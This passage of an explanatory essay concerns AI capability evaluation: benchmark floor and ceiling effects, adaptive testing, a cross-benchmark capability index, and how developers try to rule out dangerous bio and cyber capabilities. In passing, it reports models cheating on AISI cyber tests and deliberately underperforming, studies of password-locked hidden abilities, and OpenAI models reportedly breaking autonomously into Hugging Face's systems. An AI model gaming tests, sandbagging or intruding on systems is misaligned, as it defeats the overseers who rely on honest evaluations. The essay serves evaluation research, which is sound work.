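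The new test avoids the ceiling effect but has a floor effect. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. GPT-5.6 Sol and the Fable models had scored over 80% on Tier 4. The four zeros therefore can't mean that these models are poor at mathematics, and we can't use them to tell which of the four is best.

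Having to write the proof in Lean also adds a heavy task demand. An OpenAI model's proof settling a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive an advanced result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a proof but fail to translate it into Lean within the budget.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and more money, and it solved three further problems. Every solution to those three cost between $363 and $1,384, which was over the original $300 budget, so repeating the original test would not have produced them. Astra solved the first two problems in all ten of its attempts at them. Most of the unsolved problems got only two to five attempts, and the whole effort cost over $220,000. For comparing models, Epoch was right to leave these results out of the official scores, because the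 other four models didn't get the same help.

### Choosing questions for each model

Adaptive tests work for language models as well as for schoolchildren. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied the idea to six common benchmarks. They used the answers of about a hundred existing models to estimate two numbers for every question. One was its difficulty and the other its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability:

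P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

The method then gives a new model a question, updates the estimate of its ability, and picks the unused question that should be most informative at that level. A question's information is discrimination² × P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of answering correctly. If two questions are equally well matched to the model, one with twice the discrimination provides four times as much information.

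Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on models at many points during training, when developers want to detect small improvements without running thousands of questions each time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, it gave less noisy results than a standard sample with a fiftieth as many questions. Its scores also better matched those on other benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. On tests where ordinary scores levelled off late in training, the estimated ability kept rising because the method was using harder questions by then.

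It also tends to avoid faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, able models are marked wrong at least as often as weak ones, so the question has low discrimination. This works only if some of the models used for the estimates were good enough to find the correct answer, because when every model fails, a faulty question looks the same as a very hard one.

The method's weak point is its use of difficulty ratings from older models. Suppose some questions had a difficulty of 2, but their answers have since spread online and their difficulty for new models is really 0. A new model of ability 1 will get these questions right 73% of the time. Using the old difficulty, the formula will put the model's ability at 3, and the test will then choose questions that are too hard for it. New training methods can cause the same error without a leak if they make only some kinds of question easier.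 A tester can check for this by also giving new models a random sample of questions and looking for ones that they pass or fail much more often than the formula predicts.

Selection methods can only choose from existing questions. Astra, for example, would almost always solve even the best set of questions chosen from FrontierMath Tier 4.

### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark can compare GPT-4, released in 2023, with GPT-6 Astra, because the tests that suited GPT-4 are too easy for Astra and GPT-4 would score zero on the tests that challenge Astra. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale that covers both models. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, using the values that best fit all the known scores through the same logistic curve. On this scale, whose unit is arbitrary, GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5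 scores 150 and Astra scores 167.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks, much as shared questions link two school tests. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and 5% on a new one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the new one is 2.9 points harder. Model B scores 98% on the old benchmark and 60% on the new one, which puts it 3.9 points above A on the old benchmark and 3.3 points above A on the new one. The index would use a value in between, and a third model tested only on the new benchmark could go on the same scale.

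The chain is only as reliable as the benchmarks in it. If a tenth of the old benchmark's questions are faulty and always marked wrong, A's score drops from 50% to 45%, which lowers its estimated ability by 0.2 of a point. B's score drops from 98% to 88%, which lowers its estimate by 1.9 points. This false ceiling therefore lowers the estimate for the best models far more than for average ones. It can also distort the estimated difficulty of every benchmark connected to that one. Estimates for the very top models depend on the few benchmarks where those models still score well below the maximum, so one unusual result can change them a lot.

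Epoch used the index to argue that AI progress has sped up, with the best score rising about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The index is useful here because no single benchmark lasted long enough to show such a trend. But Loftus's warning about interactions also applies to acceleration, because a different scale that kept every model in the same order could make the same progress look steady. Supporting the claim requires a reason to think that a point represents the same amount of progress at 130 as at 160, and the logistic curve is a convenient assumption that doesn't provide one.

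The assumption of a single dimension is more serious because it can rank models wrongly for a particular purpose. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra beat Claude Opus 5 by 97.6% to 73.2% in OpenAI's own results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects, Opus 5 beat Astra by 63.6% to 57.2%. If each model's overall capability is a single number, one of these results has to be treated as error.

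A general factor accounts for much of the variation, since models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch found that the next largest pattern separated models good at carrying out long tasks with tools from models good at maths and at interpreting images. He called this dimension "Claudiness" because Claude models were the clearest examples of the first group. Two models can have the same index and differ widely on this dimension, just as two autistic children can have the same IQ and very different skills. Someone choosing a model to check proofs should therefore look first at its scores on unsaturated maths benchmarks.

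## Ruling out dangerous capabilities in AI systems

Before releasing a model, an AI developer has to decide whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. One success in a well-run test can show that the model has such a capability. But to release the model without extra safeguards, the developer has to show that it lacks the capability, and most of the evidence for that is failed tests. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI concluded that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

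By Bayes' rule, failing a test is strong evidence that a model lacks a capability only if models with that capability would rarely fail. Safety tests are often long and difficult, so a model with the capability could easily fail one.

Successes also need checking, because a model that seems to have completed a hard task may only have exploited a flaw in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looks for such cheating in its cybersecurity tests and has found that every model it checked attempted it.

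### Quick screens and slow tests

Expert tests are slow and expensive, so developers test models in tiers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, a model first takes automated tests that stand in for the dangerous capability. OpenAI decides in advance which scores count as a warning, and can then order a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model or an outside organisation run a laboratory study. If the model stays below the warning scores, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

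A developer that uses an automated screen to choose which models experts test can miss a dangerous one, just as a talent search misses able children who do badly on its first test. Suppose a company screens 100 models over several years, and 20 of them have a dangerous capability. The screen misses 2 of the 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80. Experts test the 26 flagged models and, if they make no mistakes, find 18 dangerous ones. Better expert tests wouldn't find the other two, because the experts never see them. If the company lowers the score needed to flag a model, the screen might miss only one dangerous model but flag 24 harmless ones, and the experts would have 43 models to test.

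OpenAI can estimate how many models its screen misses only by giving the expert tests to some of the models that passed the screen. It plans periodic deep dives for this purpose. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so its rules may have changed since (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

### A laboratory trial with nine successes

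One of the most expensive kinds of test measures whether people can do something with a model's help that they couldn't do otherwise. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work on five tasks without a teacher. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, while the rest had only the internet.

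The main outcome was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6%). The difference was well within the range of chance (p = 0.76), and two more completions in the language-model group would have put it ahead.

This looks like a floor effect, because the other 144 participants all count as failures whether they had nearly finished or barely begun. They include some of the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions, so some of the failures may reflect low effort more than lack of skill, as with the unpaid students.

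Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to finish. A trial of this size would detect such a difference about 90% of the time. But because so few participants finished, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The language-model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models might have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

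After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that language models made no difference or reduced the chance of success.

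The combined estimate uses more of the data, and other versions of the model gave similar results. The combined estimate makes a modest benefit more likely than the main comparison does. However, both intervals include 1 and 2, so neither analysis establishes a benefit or rules out a doubling.

The results from easier tasks and partial progress are more informative. In a task that involved keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). A test separates people best when about half of them pass, so it makes sense that this task came closest to showing a difference. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the language-model group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier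 ones, so a group that starts better is likely to be ahead at most of the later steps too.

The small effect may have other causes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows a manual skill better than written advice does. Models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and 40% of the people who had language models never showed them a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The average result for novices is weak evidence of what an unusually persistent one could do, and newer models may help more than those of mid-2025.

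### Counting steps on a simulated network

AISI used partial credit from the start in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. The figures in the table come from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
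|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

On a pass-or-fail test, GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 would both have scored zero, and Mythos Preview's success two months later would have seemed sudden. The step counts gave some warning. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

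Ten failures are also weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't finish than they might seem. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure. A model that averaged 16 steps would then finish about one attempt in five, and all ten attempts would fail about 9% of the time. The real steps are not equally hard, so the true chance of finishing may have been much lower, but the average alone doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was unable to finish.

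Counting steps can also exaggerate progress. The best attempt in AISI's first study completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. AISI estimates that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole exercise, or 43% of the time.

When a task's steps must be done in order, an early obstacle can also hide a model's ability to do the later ones. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's second exercise, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers, so AISI noted that the failure didn't necessarily show a weakness with industrial systems. The newer version of the model finished the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. Testers could avoid this problem by starting some attempts past the obstacle.

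Neither network has anyone actively defending it, so the successes don't show that the model could break into a well-defended one.

### How much elicitation can add

A failed test is better evidence that a model lacks a capability if the testers have tried hard to get the model to succeed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that testers try about as hard to elicit a capability as a motivated bad actor would. OpenAI says it tests models at their most capable settings, with the best tools available and in a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests.

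The simplest method is to let a model work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much six models improved on five benchmarks when their token limits rose above the usual level.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
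| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the third and fourth rows are small partly because the limits were already high. On HealthBench, however, a limit 600 times as high made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

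Raising the token limit helps more on cybersecurity tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which most attackers could afford. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. It also reports time horizons, which METR uses for software tasks. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

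Allowing more attempts also raises scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers repeatedly and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. The gains ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 25 points when the models were told after each answer whether it was right, and by 9 when they were not. Whether a safety test should include such feedback depends on the threat. A hacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but a novice who asks ten times for dangerous instructions may not be able to tell which answer is correct.

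Prompts and tools can matter just as much. Adding examples to the prompt greatly improved results on deeply nested sentences, and changing the harness did the same for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Those gains were large because the original tests had left out something the models needed, so they don't show how much a better prompt or harness helps in general.

Further training can bring out abilities that prompts don't. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested this on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples often recovered the ability without the password. This method can't measure what a model would gain from tools, or from a much larger training run that taught it something new.

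*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it can be hard to tell whether elicitation has revealed an ability or created it. The distinction often doesn't matter for a safety decision, because a model that an attacker can easily teach to do something dangerous is itself dangerous. It does matter if the examples used to teach the model contain the dangerous knowledge, since an attacker who already had them might not need the model.

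A model may also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's framework then calls for either elicitation that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

### "Cannot rule out"

Because failed tests leave so much doubt, developers sometimes add safeguards without having shown that a model is dangerous. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its threshold was the ability to give people "with basic STEM backgrounds" significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 had clearly outscored an earlier model on some related tasks. Anthropic had not determined that it crossed the threshold but could not rule this out, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The company therefore applied its stricter protections but said it might remove them if later tests showed that the model was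 below the threshold.

OpenAI similarly said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and continued testing. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had assumed in August that Astra lacked these capabilities, the model would have gone without the stricter controls for those 25 days.

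Developers don't always give uncertainty this much weight. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. Safety experts said the company's framework required safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own. OpenAI replied that these applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. In July 2026, other OpenAI models reportedly worked independently for days while breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same. But showing that a model lacks a capability takes more evidence than showing that it hasn't demonstrated one, and this matters when a developer is deciding whether to leave out a safeguard.

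One objection is that developers can never rule out a dangerous capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. If every failure could be due to poor elicitation, no test result would justify removing a safeguard. Every new model would eventually get the same warning, which would then no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

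The objection is correct if a developer has to prove that no amount of effort could ever produce the capability, but a safety decision only requires an estimate of how likely the danger is and how serious the precaution's drawbacks are. If there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, an effective precaution is worthwhile if its drawbacks are less than a twentieth as bad as the harm a dangerous model would do. Blocking a narrow range of questions about weapons easily meets that condition. Halting all development has far greater drawbacks, so it needs stronger evidence of danger or a much greater potential harm to justify it.

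A safety margin also has to be large enough to cover what better elicitation would add. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. The first score would wrongly reassure a developer who planned to act at 20%. A fixed margin in percentage points is also unreliable, because the same gain in ability on the logistic scale that takes a model from 5% to 30% would take another from 50% to 89%. When a model scores zero, the developer can't calculate a margin and needs easier tasks to find out how far the model is from success.

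### Evidence for a limited claim of absence

A developer could defend a claim such as "with standard tools and up to 100 million tokens, this model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts". This requires, among other things, testing the model on enough attempts. The table shows the highest plausible success rate, at 95% confidence, when every attempt has failed.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that an attacker with this rate succeeds at least once in 100 tries |
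|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

Even 300 failures would give little assurance of safety if attackers could try 100 times and needed only one success. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they aren't if they all fail because of the same broken tool.

A positive control with the same software, instructions and token limit can rule out a broken tool as the cause of failure. The tester should also test the skills that the dangerous task requires separately. If a model repeatedly fails at one essential skill, even with help and on easy examples, this is much better evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability than a failure at the whole task.

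The tester then needs to check that more effort has stopped helping. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", token limits beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model reach harder tasks. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score within the 100 million tokens allowed, which is fairly good evidence that more tokens alone wouldn't let it finish. Most of the other models were still improving, so their failures to finish don't support the same conclusion. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a score can also level off because of the test set-up, and a different harness might raise it.

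Independent teams should try other prompts, tools and training methods, with at least the skill and money of the attackers the developer is worried about. If they all fail and none of their methods is still producing gains, the developer has good evidence that such attackers would fail too. That conclusion would still need an expiry date, because tools improve and tokens get cheaper. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do and calls for new tests when the methods change.
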